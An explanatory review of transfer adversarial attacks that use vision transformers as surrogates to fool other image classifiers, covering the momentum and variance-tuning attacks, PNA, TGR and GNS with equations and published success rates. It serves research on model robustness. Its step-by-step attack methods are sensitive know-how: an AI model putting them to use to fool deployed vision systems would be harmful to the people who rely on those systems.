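# Attention and Token-Gradient Methods for Transferring Adversarial Examples from Vision Transformers

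## How transfer attacks work and what a vision transformer computes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For image classifiers, the alteration is faint noise, so a person still sees a dog but the classifier returns another class. Researchers first studied the effect on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, instead cut the image into patches and use an operation called attention to let each patch draw on every other. An attacker who has the model's weights can fool them too. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) ran six attacks against a standard vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Four of the attacks reduced its accuracy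 to zero on images it had previously classified correctly.

But an attacker seldom has the weights of the model they want to fool. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then gives the finished image to the target, a separately trained model whose weights the attacker has never seen. If the image also fools the target, the example has transferred. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred such attacks, distinguish them from attacks that query the target and use its scores or labels to improve the image. A transfer attack sends the target nothing until the image is done, which saves the effort of querying but makes the attack unreliable, because the attacker gets no feedback.

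### What the attacker may change, and what counts as success

Nearly all of the work on transformers concerns untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. (In a targeted attack the target has to return one particular wrong label, which is much harder to achieve.) Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the surrogate and $J$ for the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's answer moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

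$$\max_{\delta} J(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that the attacker may change any colour value of any pixel. The attacker may change all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image within this limit, which is usually 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker solves the problem using only the surrogate and hopes that the solution also works on the target.

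The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. Papers differ in which images they count. Mahmood and colleagues took, for each pair of models, 1,000 images that both classify correctly. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, used 5,000 validation images that two reference models classify correctly, and counted flipped predictions. Wang and colleagues count every image that the target misclassifies, so the target's errors on clean images raise the success rate. This probably explains why even the weakest iterative attack in their benchmark scores 39.7% against a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and only 7.5% against an ordinary vision transformer. Rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, and comparisons between attacks within one paper are safer.

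### The iterative attack and the momentum attack

Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value. The budget caps each value separately, so the steepest permitted move (to a first approximation) changes every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does this once, with a step as large as the whole budget. The iterative attack, I-FGSM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

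$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\right) \right\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result back into the budget. Some papers call this procedure BIM, and the closely related PGD starts from a random point inside the budget. The usual settings are a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, so a colour value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps.

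Repeated gradient steps produce an example that works very well on the surrogate but rather poorly on other networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images and the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the iterative attack fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. A single FGSM step fools ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The iterative attack's loss of transfer is commonly called overfitting, because the extra steps exploit details of one network's loss surface that other networks do not share.

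The momentum attack, MI-FGSM or MIM, is the standard remedy and the usual baseline. It keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right\}.$$

The division puts the gradients of all steps on the same scale, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. Directions that persist across steps build up, while those that reverse from one step to the next cancel out. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, momentum raises the success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on a vision transformer.

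Variance tuning (VMI) corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby images. The attacker averages the gradients at points sampled around the current image, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference to the image's gradient before the momentum update. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the image's own gradient cancels, leaving the average gradient of the neighbourhood. The gain is large, with 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on the vision transformer, but every step requires extra gradient computations. Variance tuning works with any surrogate, so it is a useful check on methods built for transformers. If such a method does not beat variance tuning, its results do not show that the transformer's architecture was the obstacle.

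### Inside a vision transformer

A standard vision transformer splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, its patch token, and the model adds an embedding that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, which starts without any image content. All 197 tokens pass through a stack of blocks with the same structure but different weights, where the class token gathers information about the whole image. ViT-B/16, the base-size model with 16-pixel patches, has 12 blocks, and the larger ViT-L/16 has 24.

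Each block has an attention part and an MLP part. In the attention part, several heads work in parallel. Every head multiplies the matrix of tokens $Z$, one row per token, by three learned matrices to obtain queries $Q = ZW^Q$, keys $K = ZW^K$ and values $V = ZW^V$. It then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad Z' = AV,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query or key vector. The matrix $A$ is the attention map. Its entry $A_{ij}$ specifies how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, and the softmax makes each row positive and gives it a sum of one. The output for token $i$ is thus a weighted average of all the value vectors. The block joins the outputs of its heads and mixes them with another learned matrix. The MLP part, a small two-layer network, then processes each token on its own, so that only attention moves information between tokens.

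The attention and MLP parts each have a skip connection that adds the part's input tokens to its output, so a token leaves the block as its original value plus two corrections. After the last block, the model normalises the class token and a linear classifier turns it into a score for each class. Swin has no class token and uses an average of the patch tokens instead. Hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks, such as Visformer and PiT, add stages of convolution or pooling.

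### Three paths for the gradient

To attack the model, the attacker sends the gradient backwards through this machinery, and at each attention part it divides. Take a block with one head, and leave out the normalisation and the mixing matrix. The attention part then outputs $Z + AZW^V$. A small change $dZ$ in the tokens changes the output by

$$\underbrace{dZ}_{\text{skip path}} \; + \; \underbrace{A\,(dZ)\,W^V}_{\text{value path}} \; + \; \underbrace{(dA)\,Z\,W^V}_{\text{attention path}} .$$

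This is the product rule, which applies because $Z$ affects the output through both the values and the attention map. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) write the two terms in an equivalent form and base an attack on the split between them.

Along the skip path the gradient passes back unchanged. Along the value path it flows from token $i$ to token $j$ in proportion to $A_{ij}$, with the attention map as a fixed table of weights. The attention path is more involved, because the tokens also determine the table. With $S = QK^T/\sqrt{D_h}$ for the scores before the softmax,

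$$dA_{ij} = A_{ij}\left(dS_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, dS_{ik}\right).$$

Each row of $A$ sums to one, so increasing token $i$'s weight on one token reduces its total weight on the others. The value path carries information about how the perturbation changes what the tokens contain, and the attention path carries information about how it changes which tokens they attend to. A token gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to a single token's representation, summed over all the paths that reach it.

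In the MLP part the gradient divides again, between the MLP and its skip path. That makes six combinations per block and, over twelve blocks, about 2.2 billion routes from the loss to the image, even if all heads count as one. Ordinary backpropagation sums the gradient over all these routes, which is correct for raising the surrogate's loss. But the attacker wants to raise the target's loss, and the exact sum may not be the best gradient for that. The skip gradient method had already used a deliberately inexact gradient on convolutional networks, giving more weight to the gradient that comes through a ResNet's skip connections. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it raises the momentum attack's success rate on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 73.2%, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

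### Weak transfer from transformers

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between seven ImageNet models in 2021, with a budget of 0.062 (about 16/255), and kept the best of FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack for each pair. Examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 on 89.1% of images but ResNet-50 on only 44.0%. From ViT-L/16 the rate on ResNet-50 was 43.7%, so the larger surrogate was no help. Between two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, it was 86.7%. (The paper's description of its set-up swaps the rows and columns of the table, but the caption and the worked examples agree on this reading.)

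Transfer in the opposite direction was even weaker, with examples from ResNet-50 fooling ViT-B/16 on 23.8% of images. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), perturbations made with PGD on a vision transformer rarely lowered the accuracy of a ResNet, and those made on a ResNet rarely lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers*, found poor transfer from convolutional networks to transformers and better transfer the other way. They conjecture that transformers rely less on fine high-frequency patterns and so yield perturbations less specific to one model. Naseer and colleagues cite this study for the poor transferability of large transformers, but it does not really support that claim. Its remarks on model size concern how well a transformer resists attacks, and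 its transfer tests used only the single-step FGSM.

Naseer and colleagues ran the clearest test of model size. They used three models from the DeiT family, vision transformers that need less training data than the originals, to attack a range of targets at a budget of 16. The table gives success rates in per cent. Input diversity, a general addition to the momentum attack, randomly resizes and pads the image before the attacker computes the gradient.

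| Surrogate | Parameters | PGD on ResNet-152 | Momentum on ResNet-152 | Momentum with input diversity on ResNet-152 | Momentum on ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 5 million | 23.98 | 45.56 | 68.30 | 63.84 |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 24.96 | 45.06 | 62.12 | 63.38 |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | 25.56 | 44.66 | 59.14 | 57.48 |

With the momentum attack, adversarial examples made on DeiT-B transfer to ResNet-152 no better than those made on DeiT-T. DeiT-B has about 17 times as many parameters and classifies clean images better, so one might expect it to have learned features that other good models share. Naseer and colleagues describe the transfer rate as falling with model size, but the drop is 0.9 points, or 45 of 5,000 images, and the rate rises slightly with PGD, so "flat" would be more accurate. The rate falls more clearly when the attack uses input diversity and when the target is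 ViT-L.

The transformers were weak surrogates, but they did about as well as VGG-19, an old convolutional network. In the same experiments, adversarial examples made on VGG-19 with the momentum attack fooled ResNet-152 on 46.98% of images, hardly more than those made on DeiT-B. Examples made on MNASNet, a small convolutional network, reached 54.34%. Transformers with more capacity were not better surrogates.

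Naseer and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples transfer poorly from vision transformers because of the models' features or because the attacks are weak. The answer affects defences that rely on poor transfer. Mahmood and colleagues had proposed one that answers each query with either a transformer or a large convolutional network, chosen at random. An example made on the transformer alone fooled the convolutional network only 26.3% of the time, so random selection would cut the attacker's average success to about 63%. They also showed that an attacker with the weights of both models could defeat the defence, using an attack on both at once that succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet images. Against an attacker without the weights, the pair held up much better than a single model. But if the poor transfer came from a weak attack, part of that protection would last only until someone found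 a better one.

Four explanations of the clumsiness followed, each with its own attacks:

- The gradient through the attention map is specific to the surrogate, so the attacker should skip it.
- A few tokens with extreme gradients dominate the update and lead it astray, so the attacker should suppress them.
- The ordinary loss depends on the last class token alone and leaves the information in earlier blocks unused, so the attacker should attack the class tokens of every block.
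- The perturbation overfits one fixed network, so the attacker should drop patches, heads or attention weights at random while making it.

Each of these attacks raised success rates in its inventors' experiments, often most clearly when the target was another transformer. The remaining practical questions are whether the gains carry over to convolutional networks, where the 2021 results looked worst, and whether they hold against commercial models, whose architecture and training data the attacker does not know.

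## The view that attention gradients are specific to one model

A perturbation can mislead a vision transformer by changing the content of its tokens or by changing how much they attend to one another. A change in content might make a patch of fur resemble a patch of carpet, and any network that recognises fur and carpet by similar features could make the same mistake. A change in attention alters how individual heads weigh the patches. Another transformer's heads may weigh the same patches quite differently, and a ResNet has no attention map at all. Any gain from steering the surrogate's attention is therefore unlikely to transfer to other models.

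Wei and colleagues use this view to justify their attack, Pay No Attention (PNA). They call the properties of attention "highly model-specific" and drop the gradient that passes through the attention map, so that the attacker can exploit the surrogate only through its features. If they are right, standard attacks would do badly on transformers in particular because they follow the full gradient, including the part that passes through attention. Success on other models, including convolutional ones, should also rise as the attacker removes the attention gradient from more blocks.

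### What PNA removes

For the output $Z'$ of a single head, Wei and colleagues write the split between the value path and the attention path as a matrix of derivatives. They stack the entries of each matrix into one long vector and use the Kronecker product $\otimes$, which arranges scaled copies of one matrix in the pattern of another:

$$\frac{\partial Z'}{\partial Z} = (I \otimes A)\,\frac{\partial (ZW^V)}{\partial Z} \; + \; \left((ZW^V)^T \otimes I\right)\frac{\partial A}{\partial Z} .$$

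PNA sets $\partial A/\partial Z$ to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial Z'}{\partial Z} \approx (I \otimes A)\left((W^V)^T \otimes I\right) = (W^V)^T \otimes A .$$

A single number $A_{ij}$ now scales the gradient flowing from output $i$ back to token $j$, and $W^V$ mixes the channels in the same way for every pair of tokens. The skip path and the MLP keep their gradients.

The approximation affects only the backward pass. At each of the ten steps the surrogate still computes its attention map from the current image, so its predictions and loss are exact. The map may change a good deal during the attack, but the attacker no longer aims for such changes.

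The discarded term has a simple reading. Inserting the derivative of the softmax from the previous section gives, for output token $i$,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\left(dS_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\,dS_{ik}\right)V_j ,$$

which is the covariance between the change in the scores and the values, with the attention weights as probabilities. So the attention term is large only if the token spreads its attention over several others, the perturbation moves their scores by different amounts, and their values differ. If a row of the map puts nearly all its weight on one token, the term almost vanishes.

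### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose an attention head has two one-dimensional tokens, token 1 equal to 1 and token 2 equal to 0, and all projection weights are 1. The queries, keys and values then all equal the tokens. The query of token 1 gives scores of 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The output for token 1 is $0.731 \times 1 + 0.269 \times 0 = 0.731$.

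With the map held constant, the gradient of this output with respect to each token is the attention weight. To find the attention term, suppose token 1 rises by a small amount $h$. Its query and key both rise, so its score with itself rises by $2h$ and the other score stays at 0. The covariance is $0.731 \times 0.269 \times 2h$, or $0.393h$. If token 2 rises by $h$ instead, its score rises by $h$ and takes weight away from token 1, which has the larger value, so the covariance is $-0.197h$.

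| Gradient of the first output with respect to | Value term (all that PNA keeps) | Attention term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (value 1) | 0.731 | +0.393 | 1.124 |
| Token 2 (value 0) | 0.269 | −0.197 | 0.072 |

The full gradient is about 16 times as large for token 1 as for token 2. With attention frozen it is less than three times as large. Attention feeds on itself here, because strengthening the token that already holds most of the weight draws still more weight to it, while strengthening the other token loses nearly as much as it contributes. An attacker who follows the full gradient therefore concentrates on the token that the surrogate already prefers, and a target with other preferences may hardly react to it. (The concentration does not always fall on the larger token. For the second output, the full gradients are 0.5 and 0.75, against 0.5 and 0.5 with attention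 frozen.)

Suppose the target model has the same head as the surrogate, except that its key weight is −1. Its attention weights for the first output are then 0.269 and 0.731, so the value terms swap sizes but stay positive. The attention terms change sign, to −0.393 and +0.197. The surrogate's attention gradient therefore points the wrong way for this target, while its value gradient still points the right way.

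This toy example is as favourable to PNA as one can be, and its result depends on the choice to flip the sign of the key weight. Flipping the sign of the value weight instead would reverse the value terms as well. The example shows how attention gradients could fail to transfer, but experiments would have to test whether real models differ more in their queries and keys than in their values.

Concentration also doesn't directly affect an attack that uses only the sign of each gradient. If the two tokens were pixels, an attack using either the full gradient or PNA's would increase both by the same step. The two attacks differ only when the attention term outweighs the value term. In the example, this happens when token 1 is 1.5 instead of 1. The full gradient for token 2 is then −0.099 and PNA's is +0.095, so the two attacks move token 2 in opposite directions.

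### What freezing the attention map gained

Wei and colleagues tested this view in 2021 on ViT-B/16, using the plain iterative attack at its usual settings on 2,000 ImageNet images. They divided the 12 blocks into three groups of four and switched the attention gradient on or off in each group, giving eight gradient paths. Success on other models fell as they let more attention gradient through. The attack succeeded on 29.92% of images with all of the attention gradient and 42.47% with none.

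Their ablation table, again for ViT-B/16 and 2,000 images, gives average success rates in per cent and includes a row for PNA alone.

| Attack on ViT-B/16 | Other vision transformers | Normally trained convolutional networks | Convolutional networks trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| Plain iterative attack with PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |

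PNA alone improved transfer more than either of the other two components of the full attack, PatchOut and a term that enlarges the perturbation. Its relative gain was larger on convolutional networks than on transformers, as one would expect if the surrogate's attention is useless against a model that has none. Its absolute gain was smaller on convolutional networks, and more than four in five adversarial examples still failed against the normally trained convolutional networks.

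The success rate with PNA is 42.47% in both experiments, but the rate without it is 29.92% in the path experiment and 26.97% in the ablation. The gain on transformers is therefore either 12.6 or 15.5 points, and Wei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The choice of baseline matters more, because the ablation leaves out momentum, the usual starting point. Elsewhere in the paper, the momentum attack on ViT-B/16 reaches 49.10% on transformers and 35.63% on normally trained convolutional networks. Momentum without PNA therefore did better than PNA without momentum, and nearly twice as well on convolutional networks, though the comparison is rough because the sets of images may differ. PNA might then correct a weakness that momentum also corrects.

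In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added PNA alone, which freezes attention, to the momentum attack on ViT-B. Average success on a mix of transformers and convolutional networks rose from 50.9% to 60.6%. They applied PNA in only five of the twelve blocks, which they had selected for their own method, so applying it in all twelve might have done better. Because this gain comes from a group that did not develop PNA, it is the best evidence that freezing attention helps, though it does not establish why.

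### The objection that the attention gradient is already small

Most of the doubt about the explanation comes from work on white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the weights of the very model they want to fool. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, compared the sizes of the attention term and the value term in pretrained models. In the typical case the attention term was smaller by a factor of about 20. They attribute this to the softmax, which has very small gradients when a few scores dominate the rest. In ViT-B, over 100 ImageNet images, the median ratio lay between 0.03 and 0.10 in each of the first eleven blocks and reached 0.25 only in the last. (They define the ratio in a loose matrix shorthand, so its order of magnitude is more reliable than its exact value.)

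If the attention term is that small, an ordinary attack already treats the attention map as almost constant, as Lovisotto and colleagues conclude about PGD. PNA would then only slightly change what standard attacks already do. The two-token example exaggerates the size of the attention terms, which are 54% and 73% of the value terms. If they were one twentieth of the value terms, the full gradient would favour token 1 by a factor of 3.0, compared with 2.7 with attention frozen.

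Unlike Wei and colleagues, Lovisotto and colleagues regard the missing attention gradient as a handicap, and they built an attack, Attention-Fool, to make up for it. The attacker can change only one 16 × 16 pixel square in the corner of the image, but can fill it with anything. Besides the usual loss, the attacker maximises a soft sum, over all heads and blocks, of the scores that other tokens give to the square's token. This extra loss acts on the scores before the softmax, so the softmax's small gradients do not weaken it.

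On 1,000 ImageNet images, an attack using the ordinary loss reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5%. Adding a loss that draws the class token's attention to the square reduced it to 2.6%. With momentum, the two accuracies were 3.1% and 0.1%. DeiT-B was more resistant, with accuracies of 36.0% and 33.7%, and with momentum, a variant targeting all tokens instead of the class token made the attack slightly weaker. But targeting attention strengthened attacks on most models.

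### Why removing a small term might still help

The white-box result alone does not contradict PNA. Lovisotto and colleagues tested patches on the same model they used to make them, and the theory of model-specific attention allows, and arguably predicts, an attack that is highly effective on that model and useless on others. They also used a small patch of unlimited strength, whereas the transfer attacks spread faint noise over the whole image. The size of the term is a harder problem, because removing only 5% of the total should not raise success by ten points or more.

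One reply is that an effect of 5% per block can accumulate across blocks. A rough calculation uses the median ratios for ViT-B as the sizes of the attention terms and follows a route through the attention part of all twelve blocks. If every attention term pushed the same way, they would multiply the gradient by about 2.3. If their directions were independent, they would change it by about a third. The effect is smaller on routes that take some of the skip connections. The last block contributes most to both figures, and the skip path cannot dilute the effect there because the classifier reads only the class token, so the patch tokens entering that block can influence the output only through attention and its values.

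The sign step could also make small gradient contributions matter. A pixel's gradient is a sum over a vast number of routes through the model, and where the large contributions nearly cancel, a small one can decide the sign and move the pixel a full step in the other direction. Each step also starts from the image produced by the previous one, so differences add up over ten steps. Finally, a median describes the typical entry of the gradient, but the unusual entries may be the ones that matter, which is close to the view discussed in the next section.

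These replies give a plausible account of what could happen, but none of the researchers discussed here has counted how many pixel signs PNA reverses or shown that the reversed pixels are the ones that improve transfer.

Ren and colleagues come closest to testing whether the size of the attention gradient matters for transfer. They accept PNA's premise that gradients through the attention map carry information overfitted to the surrogate. They measured the average gradient reaching the attention maps in the same five blocks under several attacks. PNA made this gradient exactly zero and had a success rate of 60.6%. Two attacks that suppress extreme gradients made it almost zero and reached 63.2% and 62.7%. Their own method, which multiplies the attention map by random numbers during the forward pass and applies a second softmax, left some of the gradient in place and reached 80.3%. They conclude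 that a vanishing gradient can help transfer but that the relation is not linear. Their method also changes what the surrogate computes, so its lead can't be attributed to gradients alone. Still, if the attention gradient were the main obstacle to transfer, PNA, which removes it entirely, should not do so much worse.

The two accounts of the softmax are also in tension. Ren and colleagues explain that their random factors push attention weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax gradient vanishes, and they count this as a benefit for transfer. Lovisotto and colleagues found very small softmax gradients in ordinary pretrained transformers. If vanishing attention gradients were enough for transfer, those models should have been good surrogates without the random factors.

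Another reply is to drop the claim that attention gradients are specific to one model but keep the attack. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest that PNA may help because it makes the gradient for each patch depend less on the other patches, and earlier work had linked strong interactions between patches to poor transfer. If so, it would not matter whether two models have similar attention.

### Whether attention really differs between models

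There is little direct evidence that attention is the model-specific part of a transformer. Wei and colleagues point to an older attack that corrupts the image regions that convolutional networks commonly rely on. It succeeded on fewer than 4% of images against each of their eight transformers, and they infer that the decisive regions vary widely from one transformer to another. But a single FGSM step, the simplest baseline, succeeded on 15% to 26% in the same experiments, so the older attack probably failed for a more basic reason, such as a poor fit to transformers as surrogates. It also chooses its target regions using a heat map computed from gradients, not attention maps.

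Research on training offers some evidence against this view. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) showed that a new transformer can copy only the attention patterns of a pretrained one, learn its own features from scratch, and match the ImageNet accuracy of fine-tuning the pretrained weights. Those attention patterns therefore do not appear to be specific to one network. A follow-up, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), found that the new model inherits the pretrained model's attention structure but remains less robust to images unlike those in training, a gap consistent with a difference in features.

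Neither result refutes PNA. The training procedure forced the student's attention to match the teacher's, so the match is little evidence of how much two independently trained transformers agree. Copying attention also worked less well when the teacher and student were trained on different datasets, and robustness to unusual images is different from robustness to adversarial ones. Still, the two papers weaken the simple view that models share features but not attention.

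They also suggest a cleaner test than those above. A teacher and a student with nearly the same attention but separately learned features could serve as surrogate and target. If attention gradients fail to transfer because attention maps differ, PNA should improve transfer only a little between these two and much more between models trained separately. If it helped as much in both cases, the improvement would have to come from something else PNA does to the gradient, such as spreading it over more tokens.

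## The view that a few extreme token gradients mislead the attack

PNA removes a whole path from the backward pass, regardless of the size of its gradients. Other attacks keep every path and change the gradient values. They start from the premise that a few tokens in each block receive gradients many times larger than the rest. If these large gradients reflect quirks of the surrogate, backpropagation carries those quirks to the image, where they outweigh the other tokens' contributions.

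Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an attack, TGR, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*. They describe the problem as gradient variance, the spread of gradient values across the tokens of a block. Variance tuning smooths the gradient at the image, but they argue that the variance inside the blocks stays large and pulls the perturbation towards features specific to one model. If they are right, reducing this variance should improve transfer, and the attacker should gain by removing the outliers rather than the ordinary gradients.

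### What TGR does to the gradient

TGR changes only the backward pass, at three places in every block: the attention map, the layer that computes the queries, keys and values (the QKV layer), and the MLP. At each place it multiplies the whole gradient by a fixed factor (0.25 for the attention map, 0.75 for the QKV layer and 0.25 for the MLP), then sets the entries of the most extreme tokens to zero. It takes $k$ tokens from each end of the ranking, and the standard setting is $k=1$.

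At the QKV layer and the MLP, the gradient is a table with one row per token and one column per channel. TGR searches each channel separately, so a token can lose its entry in one channel and keep it in the next. With $k=1$, each channel loses 2 of its 197 entries, about 1%. (The printed algorithm can also be read as zeroing the token in all channels at once, but the text treats the channels as independent.)

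Each head's attention map has a 197 × 197 gradient, in which each entry corresponds to a pair of tokens. TGR zeroes the whole row and column containing an extreme entry. When two extreme entries lie in different rows and columns, TGR zeroes 784 of the 38,809 entries, or 2%.

The fixed factors affect far more of the gradient than the zeroing does, and they multiply along each path. The attention path runs through both the attention map and the QKV layer, so its gradient keeps 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of its size. The value path keeps 75%, the MLP path 25%, and the skip paths 100%. TGR is therefore partly a milder PNA, because it cuts the attention gradient to a quarter of its former size relative to the value gradient. It also gives more relative weight to the skip connections, much as the skip gradient method does on convolutional networks.

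### One channel before and after

If a channel has five tokens with gradients 0.02, −0.01, 0.90, 0.03 and −0.75, the variance is 0.273, nearly all of it due to the third and fifth tokens. Zhang and colleagues define an extreme token as one in the "top-k or bottom-k gradient magnitude", which can be read in two ways that change what TGR does next. The extremes are 0.90 and −0.75 if the ranking uses signed values, but 0.90 and −0.01 if it uses absolute values.

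| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 | −0.75 | 0.273 |
| Zeroing by signed value | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Zeroing by absolute value | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.75 | 0.093 |

Although the word "magnitude" suggests absolute values, the purpose of the method suggests signed ones, because zeroing −0.01 barely changes the variance and leaves the other outlier dominating the channel. Ming, Ren and colleagues developed their own attack from TGR, and in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* they write TGR's search as a maximum over signed gradients. The signed reading is therefore more likely, though their formula covers only the largest value, not the smallest.

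Under the signed reading, tokens 3 and 5 dominate the channel before the edit and contribute nothing to it afterwards. If the channel belongs to an MLP, the factor of 0.25 then shrinks the remaining values to 0.005, −0.0025 and 0.0075 and lowers the variance by a further factor of 16. Tokens 3 and 5 still affect the attack, because their gradients reach the image along the skip path.

### Lower variance and better transfer

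Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with momentum and the usual settings. They also measured the gradient variance in the blocks of ViT-B/16 while making adversarial examples for 100 images. The table lists those measurements beside the same attacks' success rates on seven other transformers, averaged over the rates they report for each target.

| Attack on ViT-B/16 | Variance in the last blocks | Variance in the middle blocks | Variance in the first blocks | Average variance | Success on seven other transformers (%) |
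|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 7.5 | 37.6 | 70.9 | 38.7 | 49.9 |
| Variance tuning | 4.0 | 19.1 | 34.0 | 19.1 | 62.4 |
| TGR | 1.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 69.8 |

The variance grows as the gradient propagates back towards the image, more than ninefold under the momentum attack and about fourfold under TGR. Attacks with lower variance also transfer better, as the theory predicts.

But the fixed factors alone would produce much of this pattern. Multiplying a set of numbers by 0.25 divides its variance by 16, and TGR applies its factors in every block, so they damp the growth from one block to the next. Variance relative to the gradient's typical size would have been a fairer measure. Shrinking a gradient does not in itself change an attack that uses only its sign. The factors can still affect the attack by changing the balance between paths, but that would be a different explanation from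 outliers.

### Which part of TGR does the work

Zhang and colleagues switched their method on and off at each of the three places, using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. They count the surrogate as one of the eight transformer targets, which raises the average in every row. The right-hand column excludes the surrogate, assuming that the attack always fools it.

| Where TGR acts | Success on eight transformers, surrogate included (%) | Success on the seven others (%) |
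|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (momentum attack) | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| Attention map | 67.4 | 62.7 |
| QKV layer | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| MLP | 57.3 | 51.2 |
| Attention map and QKV layer | 69.7 | 65.4 |
| Attention map and MLP | 69.3 | 64.9 |
| QKV layer and MLP | 66.0 | 61.1 |
| All three | 73.6 | 69.8 |

Of the components TGR modifies, the attention map contributes the most. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its role in relating pairs of tokens, which strongly influences the output. Their results also allow a simpler explanation, that attention gradients are model-specific. PNA, which drops the attention gradient, averages 62.8% on the same seven transformers, against 62.7% for TGR acting on the attention map alone, which weakens that gradient and removes its outliers. This part of TGR therefore supports the simpler explanation at least as well as it supports the view about outliers. It also leaves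 unexplained why weakening so small a term should help.

The last seven points, from 62.7% to 69.8%, come from the QKV layer and the MLP, which PNA does not modify. The MLP adds only 1.3 points by itself but 4.4 when combined with the other two components.

The table does not separate scaling from zeroing, though, since each row applies both or neither. Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating them when they test different values of $k$. Success rises sharply when $k$ goes from 0 to 1 and falls beyond 3, when more than six tokens are zeroed in each channel. They attribute the fall to distortion, since zeroing many tokens moves the gradient far from the true one. The rise from 0 to 1 would be due to zeroing if the scaling factors stayed in place at $k=0$, which their algorithm implies but they do not specify. They also adapted the method to a ResNet, where it beat the momentum attack,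 so the benefit is not limited to transformers.

### The case against the ordinary gradients

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling* that mild gradients, rather than extreme ones, are the "main culprits" behind poor transfer. They consider zeroing large gradients wasteful because they think those gradients give an adversarial example its strength. Their attack, GNS-HFA, shrinks the mild gradients instead.

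Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS), the first half of the name, acts on the gradients of the queries, keys and values. For each channel $l$ it computes the mean absolute gradient $\mu_l$, then the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these means over all channels. A channel counts as mild if $\mu_l < \mu + u\sigma$, where the attacker chooses $u$, normally 1. In a mild channel, every entry $g$ becomes

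$$g \cdot \tanh\left(\left|\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}\right|\right),$$

so entries close to $\mu$ nearly vanish and entries far from it survive. The loud channels above the threshold pass through unchanged. If the channel means followed a bell curve, about 84% of channels would count as mild at $u=1$.

Zhu and colleagues tested this diagnosis by deleting either the mild or the extreme gradients on ViT-B/16, for thresholds $u$ between −1 and 1. Deleting the mild ones gave the higher success rate at every threshold. Deleting the mild gradients also worked better on CaiT-S/24, a deeper transformer, but by less than two points, since both success rates stayed between about 75.5% and 77.25%.

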